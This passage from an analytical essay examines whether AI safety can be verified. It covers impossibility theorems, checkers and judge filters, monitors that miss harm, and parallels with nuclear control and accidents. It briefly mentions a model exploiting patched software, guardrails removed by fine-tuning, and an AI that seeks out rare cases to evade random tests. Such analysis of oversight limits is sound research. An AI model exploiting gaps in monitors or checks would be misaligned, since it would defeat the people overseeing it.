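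*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that a network only four units wide can carry out any computation if it repeatedly processes its own output. Verifying such a network is very slow in the worst case if its running time is limited, and undecidable if there is no limit. The undecidable case is an idealization, though, because four numbers can hold an unlimited memory only if they have unlimited precision.

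Melo and colleagues therefore propose that every AI system should be guaranteed to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps, for instance by using a counter. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result. Melo and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that if a system always stops, people can in principle check whether it is safe. The system may still be unsafe, and the check may still take far too long.

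### Rule 30 and computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, is more concerned with how long a prediction takes. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can learn its outcome without in effect running every step. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, whereas anyone may be able to learn the outcome of an irreducible process by waiting as long as the process itself takes.

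His best-known example, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), is Rule 30. It starts with a row of cells that are all white except for one black cell, and each row determines the next. If a cell and its right-hand neighbor are both white, the cell directly below takes the color of the left-hand neighbor. Otherwise it takes the opposite color. From the top, the middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and the later cells look random. Wolfram suspects that there is no shortcut for computing the billionth cell, but this was still unproved in 2019, when he offered a prize for settling it.

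Wolfram thinks the same holds for AI. If people can always use a shortcut to predict what a system will do, the system is doing less computation than it could, so restricting AI to predictable behavior reduces its computational power. This is close to the conclusion of the argument from unforeseen solutions, and it explains why engineers cannot always calculate what a system will do without a trial run.

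An irreducible system can still have reliable limits. In Rule 30, a cell depends only on its nearest neighbors in the row above, so the pattern can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction. After 1,000 steps, every cell more than 1,000 places from the middle is therefore certain to be white still. Computational power is also different from usefulness. A calculator is more useful than Rule 30 for preparing a tax return, even though the middle column of Rule 30 may be irreducible.

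The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found in 2004 that some irreducible processes are predictable when described in less detail. They studied the 256 rules of the same simple kind as Rule 30. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that correctly described how the blocks change. Where such a rule exists, people can run the coarse version without running the fine one, and the coarse version may be simple enough to have a shortcut. They found coarse versions for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Rule 30 was among the 16 for which they found none, though they could not tell whether a longer search would have succeeded.

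People predict the behavior of gases in the same way, from pressure and temperature rather than the path of each molecule. Whether this helps with AI depends on the level of detail at which the harm would appear. An investor who wants to know whether a trading program will stay within its budget can ignore most of what it does. But a single wrong digit in a drug dose can kill a patient, and a coarse description might omit that digit.

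### The theorems of 2025 and 2026

More recent papers try to extend these limits to realistic AI systems. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying an AI system's safety is *coNP-complete*. This would mean that a single counterexample is enough to prove a system unsafe, but that no known method can confirm the safety of every safe system without enormous running times in the worst case.

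The proof starts from a logical formula with *m* yes-or-no variables. Yao builds a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The system is perfectly safe only if all 2^*m* inputs make the formula true, and deciding whether they do is a standard coNP-complete problem. The proof assumes that the system is flexible enough to represent any such formula, that safety must hold for every input, and that people tolerate only an error rate below 2^−*m*, which is too low to allow even one unsafe input.

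Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from powerful AI. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days. He holds that this tolerance falls within the range where verification is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. His own formula implies the opposite, because the threshold 2^−*m* shrinks as systems become more complex. At *m* = 100 it is less than one in 10^30, so a tolerance of one in a billion is far outside the range that the proof covers. About three billion random trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a billion, however large *m* is. Yao would object that a powerful AI system seeks out the rare cases that suit its goals instead of meeting inputs at random. This is a serious reason to distrust random tests, but it is a prediction about how such systems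 will behave, not part of the theorem.

Yao also claims that the safe settings of a neural network have zero volume among all possible settings. The proof fails because it treats a network's safety margin as a continuous function of its settings, which implies that a network with some margin to spare stays safe under any small enough change. If even one such network exists, the safe settings have a positive volume. They may still be rare, as in Yao's simulation of 50,000 random policies, where 0.372% had a hazard probability below 1%.

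A second paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), argues that every useful network must be full of catastrophic failures. It defines a catastrophe as an abrupt change in output after a small change in input. That definition includes correct behavior, such as a spelling checker accepting "receive" and flagging "recieve".

Gumbau Mezquita makes a more careful case in a June 2026 paper, proving that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and quickly. For systems with unlimited input, this follows from Rice's theorem. The problem is also undecidable for finite hardware if the guarantee must cover every possible finite configuration. He allows that a search can settle the question for one fixed finite system, but in the worst case it would take hopelessly long.

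He then considers systems that rewrite themselves. If the rewriting process turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. He argues that using a second AI system as supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to understand everything the first system does is subject to the same theorem.

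Gumbau Mezquita goes too far when he concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. A program that prints a number and rewrites itself each day to print the next one never stops changing its behavior, yet it is easy to prove that it will never print anything but a number. The theorem rules out a method that works for every self-modifying program, but designers can choose a program whose changes they understand. He recognizes this option himself when he discusses limiting a system to a fixed set of permitted changes, which would make it less able to improve.

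In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann draws on many of these results to argue that nobody can generally guarantee that a complex AI system will do what people intend in every situation it may meet. His reasons are that the limits of computation restrict verification, monitors miss some harmful behavior, and training rewards imperfect substitutes for what people want. But he writes that the theorems are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. He mainly opposes the idea that researchers could solve alignment once and then stop worrying about it. His evidence supports that objection but does not rule out guarantees about narrow tasks.

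### Relying on many competing systems

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, including the computer scientist Hector Zenil, accept that control over AI can never be complete. They argue from the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel that any sufficiently general AI system will be unpredictable. Instead of seeking complete control, they propose that people cultivate many AI systems with different goals, so that no single system dominates and people can side with whichever ones best serve human interests.

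Their 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, gives a mathematical reason. If the systems are independent, the probability that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Diversity therefore helps only if the remaining systems can stop a harmful one in time. Independence is also doubtful for systems trained on much the same text.

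To test the idea, the group ran ten ethical debates among chatbots and analyzed 1,029 comments. In one version a human expert tried to provoke commercial models such as ChatGPT, and in the other two openly available models provoked other open models. The commercial models rarely changed their positions, while the open ones did so often and expressed a wider range of views. The group takes this diversity as a sign of resilience, but no system in the debates had to prevent another from doing harm. Großmann's argument that even well-aligned systems can produce harmful results together is a reason for caution.

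### What a reliable checker must reject

The theorems do limit what a general checker can do. A checker is *sound* if it never passes a harmful program and *complete* if it passes every safe one. No checker can be both and always reach a verdict, so a sound checker must reject some safe programs or never reach a verdict on them. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) reaches the related result that a verification method can have any two of soundness, coverage of all inputs, and a practical running time, but not all three.

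Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. But any sound checker can be improved, because when someone proves that a rejected program is safe, engineers can add it to the programs the checker accepts. The theorems therefore don't set a fixed limit on how many safe programs a checker can accept.

Rejecting a safe program also need not sacrifice any capability, because a different program may do the same thing and pass. In the model that Alfonseca and colleagues use, harming people is an explicit instruction. A checker could guarantee safety by passing only programs whose text does not contain that instruction. It would reject many safe programs that contain the instruction but never carry it out, but deleting the unused instruction would let them pass without changing their behavior. In this model, the checker can therefore guarantee safety without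 ruling out any useful behavior.

The filter that Melo and colleagues propose works in a similar way. A "judge" program checks each output of the AI system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. As long as the system and the judge always finish running, no output that the judge would reject can get out. The filter increases running time and somewhat reduces accuracy.

Both methods require that someone can recognize a harmful act just before it happens. Engineers cannot delete the instruction to prescribe a drug whose side effects will appear in ten years, because it looks just like the instruction to prescribe any other drug. Here a sound checker must require evidence about consequences and reject any action that lacks it. Gumbau Mezquita describes a scheme in which an AI system must attach a proof of safety to every action. The checker can then be simple and fast, but the system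 cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long or too hard to find. The checker would probably reject unforeseen solutions most often, since people are less likely to have worked out their proofs beforehand.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that the loss would be enormous. Their preprint gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no general multiplication. A program can decide every statement in it, but they consider it far too weak for general intelligence. The example is a poor guide to what designers must give up, because engineers can prove that a calculator multiplies correctly. Designers need to answer only one question about one machine, and that doesn't require a language in which every question can be decided.

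Some requirements, though, cause a loss of capability that no rewriting can avoid. For simplicity, suppose that each program turns one whole number into another, and that people accept only programs that a sound checker has confirmed will finish on every input. Number the accepted programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Now consider the rule "given *n*, run accepted program *n* on the number *n* and add one". This rule always finishes, because every accepted program does. But its result differs from that of program 1 on input 1, from that of program 2 on input 2, and so on down the list, so no accepted program computes it, however a programmer writes it. This particular rule is useful only for the proof. The proof shows that such a requirement always excludes something programs could otherwise do, but not whether it excludes anything people want.

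## The comparison with nuclear technology and the view that harms cannot be separated from benefits

The theory of computation does not settle whether people would have to give up anything they want from AI to get a guarantee. Some writers approach this question by comparing AI with nuclear fission. The discovery of fission led to electricity, medical tracers and bombs, and nobody has found a way to make the bombs impossible while keeping the other two. If AI is similar, people may have to accept its harms, including foreseeable ones, along with its benefits.

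The comparison can mean any of three things:

- *Dual use*: one technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.
- *Hazardous by-products*: people who want only the peaceful ends still produce something dangerous along the way.
- *Normal accidents*: some systems are so intricate and so fast that serious accidents are inevitable, however careful the operators are.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Dual use need not involve anything unforeseen, since the physicists who built the atomic bomb knew what it was for. By-products can also be foreseen, like the spent fuel of a power station. Normal accidents always involve something the operators did not foresee, so the claim about them is the closest to premise 3.

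The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, uses the comparison to argue against the hope that "AI for good" projects will make up for AI's harms. Even if nuclear power were perfectly clean, she argues, governments would still have to regulate nuclear weapons and try to prevent nuclear war, because no amount of clean electricity makes a bomb less destructive. She adds that, in reality, even good uses create hazardous by-products.

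The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had made the much broader claim that every technical advance requires giving something up, that nobody can separate its harmful effects from its useful ones, and that it always has effects nobody foresaw. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he argued that researchers had to go through the atomic bomb to reach atomic power, because an explosion was the simplest use of the atom. The dates only partly support him. Enrico Fermi's group ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before anyone exploded a bomb, but useful electricity came after the bomb.

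Refrigerators are a better test of Ellul's thesis. For decades manufacturers filled them with chlorofluorocarbons, which chemists in the 1970s found to be a threat to the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase these gases out, and refrigerators kept working with other gases. People had separated a serious, unforeseen harm from its benefit. Ellul could reply that many of the replacements were strong greenhouse gases. But then his thesis is only that every technology does some harm, which is probably true but leaves open whether the harm is large enough to matter.

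### One path to power and to bombs

In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, and three company executives. They worked nearly full-time for seven weeks. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and the State Department official Dean Acheson.

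Most early proposals would have outlawed atomic bombs and sent inspectors to catch violators. The board unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard because it considered peaceful and military development "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A country could mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors without breaking its promise not to build a bomb, and it would then have most of what it needed to build one. Its neighbors could rely only on its promise to stop there.

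Inspection also had practical problems. The board cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. No inspector could search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle he had never heard of. The board's worry about methods the overseers had not considered is premise 2 in a different setting. It proposed that the overseers do the research themselves, so that they would be the first to know of any new method.

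Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every dangerous activity. The board called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb:

1. getting the raw materials
2. producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality
3. turning that material into a weapon

Nations and companies could do the rest under license. The clearest example was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research, and small research reactors also qualified. The board was less sure about large power reactors but would allow them if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which could still produce power but could not readily be used to make bombs. It estimated that a country that seized the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

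The board admitted that this separation was incomplete. Safe reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make, and each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. The board concluded that any atomic energy program would have to rely on its operators' motives to rule out the manufacture of bomb material. The plan therefore dealt with the remaining danger by giving ownership of the dangerous plants to an authority that had no country to arm. The Soviet Union would not accept an amended version, the Baruch Plan, and no such authority was ever created.

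### How denaturing works and how to undo it

*Denaturing* uranium means adding uranium-238 to it, which spoils it as an explosive but leaves it usable as reactor fuel. This relies on a difference between *isotopes*, which are forms of one element with the same chemistry but different weights. A neutron of any speed can split an atom of uranium-235, whereas uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons. A bomb needs a chain reaction that grows enormously before the material blows itself apart, so its uranium-235 must be fairly pure. A reactor can run on a much weaker mixture because each fission needs to cause only one more.

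The board expected denaturing to cause "no essential loss of effectiveness" in peaceful uses. If it was right, denaturing would have almost no *capability cost*, the loss of useful performance from making something safer or more predictable.

After the government released the plan in late March, some of the public thought denaturing was a complete solution. Twelve leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, corrected this misunderstanding on April 9 in a statement in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that a system of control "based solely on denaturing" could not provide adequate safety, and that the board had never claimed it could. Two of the signers, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had served on the board, so the statement was a clarification of the board's position.

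The weakness of denaturing is that it can be reversed. Ordinary chemical methods cannot remove the added isotope, because it has the same chemistry as the explosive one, but a plant that separates isotopes can. The United States had already built huge plants of this type at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a smaller one would do. The scientists estimated that a country would need one to three years to build such a plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had a plant. They therefore advised against counting on even a year's delay unless there was good reason to believe that no such plant existed. They added that in some cases denaturing would only make a bomb much weaker.

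So denaturing delays the making of a bomb, and the delay is useful only if other countries notice what is happening. The idea has held up well for uranium. Most power reactors today run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and governments treat anything below 20% as unsuitable for a practical bomb. The idea has not held up well for plutonium, where the denaturant is plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that can set off the chain reaction too early. Despite this problem, the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Barnard and colleagues had allowed for this when they wrote that new methods might make denatured material usable and that the line between safe and dangerous would not stay fixed.

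### Reactors and the time to react

Nuclear technology seems obviously more predictable than AI, because physicists can calculate how a reactor will behave and nobody can do the same for a large neural network. The calculation starts with *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. At *k* = 1 the power is steady. At *k* = 1.001 it grows by a tenth of a percent with each generation of neutrons and doubles after 693 generations. In Nave's example in *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, a generation takes a thousandth of a second, so the power would double in 0.693 seconds, too fast for any operator to react.

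Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. Fission leaves behind unstable fragments, and some of these release neutrons as they decay. In Nave's example, 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed by an average of 14 seconds. The average generation then takes

0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 14 s ≈ 0.092 s

and 693 generations take 63.8 seconds. That gives machinery enough time to move the control rods, which absorb neutrons. According to *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, a training text for reactor operators, control would be impossible without the delayed neutrons.

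If *k* exceeds 1 by more than the share of neutrons that are delayed, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth, and the power again doubles in a fraction of a second. Most analysts think this happened at Chernobyl in 1986, where the graphite tips of the shutdown rods initially sped up the reaction. Engineers cannot predict which atom will split next, but they only need to keep *k* within a limit.

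A reactor may not be safe even after its chain reaction has stopped. Nave notes that at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, safety devices shut down the chain reaction within nine seconds of the event that started the accident. Part of the core still melted, because the fission fragments in the fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling.

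The American sociologist Charles Perrow built his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) around this case. He argued that such accidents come from two properties of a system, *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the operators neither expect nor see. Tight coupling means that each event quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex, but its parts are loosely connected, so a mistake in one department rarely ruins another. Many dams are tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small faults can combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening. More safety devices do not necessarily help, because each one adds parts that can interact.

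Perrow's theory is hard to test. By "normal" he meant built into the system, not frequent, so decades without an accident would not refute it. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organizations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, partly by learning from small failures. Perrow himself did not want to abandon every system in which he thought accidents were inevitable. He would have given up nuclear power, but he thought people should keep flying and make it safer, because a plane crash has a limited number of victims.

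### Castle Bravo

Barnard and colleagues were right that a chain reaction requires uranium, but they were too cautious about fusion, the joining of light atoms that powers the sun. They thought people might never learn to reproduce its conditions on earth. Within seven years American scientists had done so for an instant in a hydrogen bomb. On March 1, 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, they tested a version with a new solid fuel. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected about 6 megatons, the force of 6 million tons of TNT, but the explosion reached 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons.

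The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, an easily fused form of hydrogen. Almost all the rest was lithium-7, which fast neutrons can break apart, also producing tritium. The scientists had not realized how much the fuel would add to the explosion, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes a physics paper, dated the same day as the test, whose estimate for one such lithium-7 reaction was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had its own estimate for producing tritium from lithium-7, based mostly on measurements that already existed.

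The surprise arose because scientists had underestimated one quantity, not because of a gap in the laws of physics. More careful work beforehand might have corrected the estimate. The surprise resembles those that Turing blamed on his own hurried calculations. The National Security Archive noted in 2014 that the exact reason for the error was still classified, so lithium-7 may not fully explain it.

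According to Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, the Castle Bravo test overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation and was the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. Fallout also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The boat had been 14 miles outside the US Navy's marked danger area. The Navy had drawn the area's boundaries to keep foreign observers away, without regard to health.

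The radiological harm from the Bravo test depended on where the bomb exploded as well as on its yield, so a planner who had predicted the yield correctly could still have been wrong about who would suffer. Bravo exploded on a coral reef and threw huge quantities of radioactive debris into the air. The 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in 1961 did far less radiological harm because its fireball never touched the ground.

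The Bravo test is a good reason to doubt engineers who claim to understand a technology completely, but it is weaker evidence for the argument from unforeseen solutions. The engineers knew that the device would explode, but they underestimated its yield and how far the fallout would spread. An AI system, unlike a bomb, searches for ways to reach a goal, so it may produce a *kind* of result that nobody considered, which a safety margin on the expected result would not cover.

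### The critics' case

Many specialists think the comparison is misleading. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives three reasons. First, AI has uses in every part of the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Second, AI has no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have brought them into China despite export controls. Third, even a crude atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

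AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear technology. Moving a reactor or a set of centrifuges across a border takes great effort, and other countries can see it happening. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that very little can stop an AI model from spreading once a company has released it for anyone to download. They add that users can cheaply remove a model's guardrails by training it a little further on dangerous material. Making denatured uranium usable in weapons again, by contrast, takes an industrial plant.

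The political scientist Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, focuses on public release and quotes two other experts who say nuclear technology has no equivalent to giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. The head of an AI company decides to release a model rather than launch a weapon, and the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons still thinks the comparison is helpful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and she sees a similar danger in letting a few executives make decisions that could affect millions of people.

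Most of these objections are about policy, and they are good reasons to doubt that governments could control AI the way they control uranium. But if AI is more useful, easier to copy and harder to keep from the public than nuclear technology, as the critics' evidence suggests, its harms are also harder to separate from its benefits.

Klyman and Piliero's main argument is that a sharp line separates civil from military nuclear programs, while no "mode" separates peaceful from harmful AI systems. They point out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, whereas an AI system that helps chemists design a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate how sharp the nuclear line is. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich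 it for a bomb. But inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample and tell which side of the line it is on. Nobody has a comparable measurement for an AI model's knowledge of chemistry.

### What an imperfect comparison can teach

Hatz (2025) accepts nearly all of these differences but denies that they make the comparison useless. Her paper, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most critics of the comparison assume that people use it to find policies to copy, but she found that researchers also use it in ways that do not require a close similarity.

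AI researchers borrow concepts from nuclear history. One group adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back from racing to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's computers. Researchers also learn from failures. According to one account, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Governments also seriously discussed international ownership of uranium in 1946, which makes similarly ambitious proposals for AI seem less absurd.

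Hatz's most interesting claim is that differences can be instructive in themselves. Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Those who examined the idea found that software would be harder for inspectors to track than uranium. Some researchers concluded that governments should track advanced chips instead, since these are physical objects from a few suppliers. They might have thought of this without the comparison, but it showed them what a control system needs.

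Her 43 works are a biased sample of opinion, however. She included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, which would have excluded most writers who think the comparison worthless. The historian Tooze (2026) worries in *Against historic normalization* that historical analogies tend to comfort people. Anyone who compares AI with the nuclear arms race knows that the race did not end in nuclear war, and may unconsciously assume that AI will turn out just as well.

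The comparison also depends on which nuclear example is used. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), compares AI to nuclear winter rather than to a sudden nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, damage would spread through the climate and food supply in complex and uncertain ways. This comparison is closer to Ellul's and Perrow's arguments than a comparison with the bomb is.

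### What carries over to AI

Nuclear technology's dual-use problem applies almost completely to AI. Anthropic reported that the improvements that made its model Mythos Preview better at repairing security flaws in software also made it better at exploiting them. The company had not trained it specifically for either skill. In one test on roughly 7,000 entry points into software projects, the model took full control of ten fully patched targets, while two earlier models each caused one serious crash and got no further. A person who repairs a flaw has to understand how an attacker could use it, so a model with one skill would probably have much of the other. The link between benefit and harm is weaker in other areas. A program that plays only Go can't help anyone attack a hospital, and developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a general model while leaving the rest.

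But dual use does not support the argument from unforeseen solutions, because full control concerns only what a system's *users* would reject. A terrorist who asks for a nerve poison would not reject it. A system that its users fully control could be the most dangerous kind if the wrong people used it. Dual use is therefore a reason to control who has access to AI, which was also the board's approach to uranium in 1946.

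The claim about by-products applies only partly to AI. Bryson's main example is that useful AI also lets someone identify how people will vote, who might found an opposition party and who might expose wrongdoing. Radioactive waste can injure people even if nobody wants it to, whereas a list of likely dissidents is dangerous mainly because someone may use it. Her example is therefore close to dual use. The hatred that Harari blames on recommendation algorithms is a better parallel to waste, since nobody asked for it.

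Even in social media, benefit and harm are less closely tied than in a nuclear reactor. Fission always produces radioactive fragments, so no engineer can design a reactor that avoids them. A social media company could reward something other than engagement and delete its records of users' politics, though it might earn less. However, a power station can bury its waste, while nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy of a leaked database.

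Whether Perrow's claim applies depends on how people use AI. Large neural networks have plenty of interactive complexity, since even their designers cannot trace most of what happens inside them, but people can choose how tightly to couple them to other systems. There is slack at every step if a chatbot drafts letters and a clerk reads them before posting, but almost none if programs act on one another's outputs within milliseconds. On May 6, 2010, automated selling by programs far simpler than today's AI helped push the Dow Jones index of US shares down by about 600 points in five minutes. The index recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes.

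After that crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading for individual shares whose prices move too sharply. A pause does not require anyone to predict what the programs will do, and it slows traders only a little. Companies could build similar pauses into groups of AI agents. But this kind of slack costs money every day and prevents an accident only occasionally, so a company under pressure from faster rivals always has a reason to remove it, much as the staff in Aguirre's analogy stop waiting for their slow executive.

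## The view that results can be predicted even when actions cannot

A reactor operator does not know which atom will split next but can say how much power the reactor will produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people can similarly predict what a mind more capable than their own will bring about without predicting the steps it will take. If he is right, people could rule out harm from a solution they did not foresee, and premise 3 of the argument would be false.

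Yudkowsky set out the idea in two essays in October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises* he wrote that the unpredictability of an intelligent opponent is "not at all like noise or randomness". A day later, in *Belief in Intelligence*, he asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either man's next move, he could only pick the one that looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. But he does expect Kasparov to win, and the game could prove that prediction wrong.

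His everyday example is a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the driver's turns but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the trip had started from a different house. Astronomers predict the planets by calculating forward from their present positions, but the passenger doesn't even need to know the starting point. The passenger only needs to know that the driver wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

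### Surer of the winner than of the move

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, make the same point with the chess engine Stockfish 17. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they say that it is impossible only in some respects. A person playing Stockfish cannot predict its next move but can easily predict that it will win. They expect that the smarter an AI is, the harder it will be to predict its actions and the easier it will be to predict that it will reach whatever it is steering toward.

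Information theory gives a way to compare the two predictions. The surprise of an event with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits. If a player thinks Stockfish is equally likely to make any of eight moves, whichever one it makes carries 3 bits of surprise. Forty such moves carry 120 bits, so the chance of guessing them all is about 1 in 10³⁶. If the same player is 99% sure that Stockfish will win, its victory carries only about 0.0145 bits.

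The prediction that a chess engine will win becomes more certain as the engine gets stronger. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, rising to 91% at 400 points and 99% at 800. If we ignore draws, the surprise of the stronger player's win falls from 0.40 bits to 0.14 and then to 0.014. The surprise of a single move need not exceed 4.3 bits when there are 20 legal moves, however strong the engine is, because a forecaster can give each move the same probability.

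These figures depend on the gap in skill between the players. Nobody can predict the winner when Stockfish plays a copy of itself. A superintelligence with equally capable rivals might also fail to achieve its goal, so observers could be unsure of both its actions and the result.

### Surprising moves and random moves

You can be unsure of every move in a chess game and still be sure of the result, even though the moves determine it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, which names this state of mind after Vernor Vinge, explains it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue, in the same position, picks its move at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players at every turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

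Your lists leave out how the moves work together. Someone with unlimited computing power could trace every continuation and work out the result from the moves. Real people know the rules of chess but not all their consequences. Turing had this limitation in mind when he said that machines surprised him.

An unlikely move by Deep Blue should therefore worry you. Deep Blue chooses the move it rates most likely to win, so if it passes over the move you thought best, it has probably found a better one. An unlikely move by RandomBlue should reassure you, because it has only drawn a move that you had good reason to rate as unlikely. The commentators who took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake were treating AlphaGo like RandomBlue.

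But this reasoning is only as strong as the evidence that the system is competent in the position it faces. After Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, AlphaGo played several strange moves that were bad, and it lost. Anyone who had learned from move 37 to assume that every strange move was a good one would have misjudged them.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that being able to predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it had much to do with intelligence. One pointed out that nobody can calculate the path of a pinball, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but that the probabilities of each of Kasparov's moves don't show that he will win unless one also knows he is trying to. By this test a reactor is like a pinball machine, because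 its operators can calculate the power from averages over many atoms without assuming that the atoms have a goal.

A thermostat is a better counterexample. If it is set to 20°C, people can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. As with Kasparov, each action depends on the result being aimed for, but a thermostat has no intelligence. The reader who raised this example concluded that there is nothing mysterious about predicting a control system's results without predicting its actions. That supports Yudkowsky's view, since people have relied on such predictions for a long time. It also shows that the predictions rely on the owner having chosen the thermostat's goal, by turning a dial.

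### Approving a machine without knowing its moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that, where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Yampolskiy's proof relies on the same limit. Designers must therefore decide whether to run a machine without knowing exactly what information it will receive, what its internal state will be, or what it will do. A machine that designs its own successor must make the same kind of decision.

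Deep Blue's programmers at IBM made such a decision before the match with Kasparov. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they knew how the program searched possible continuations of a game, which justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win and would do so effectively.

Given Vinge's principle, designers have to find out what a machine is trying to achieve and whether it is good at achieving it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* asks how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their early mistakes. Answering these questions doesn't require anyone to foresee the agent's particular actions.

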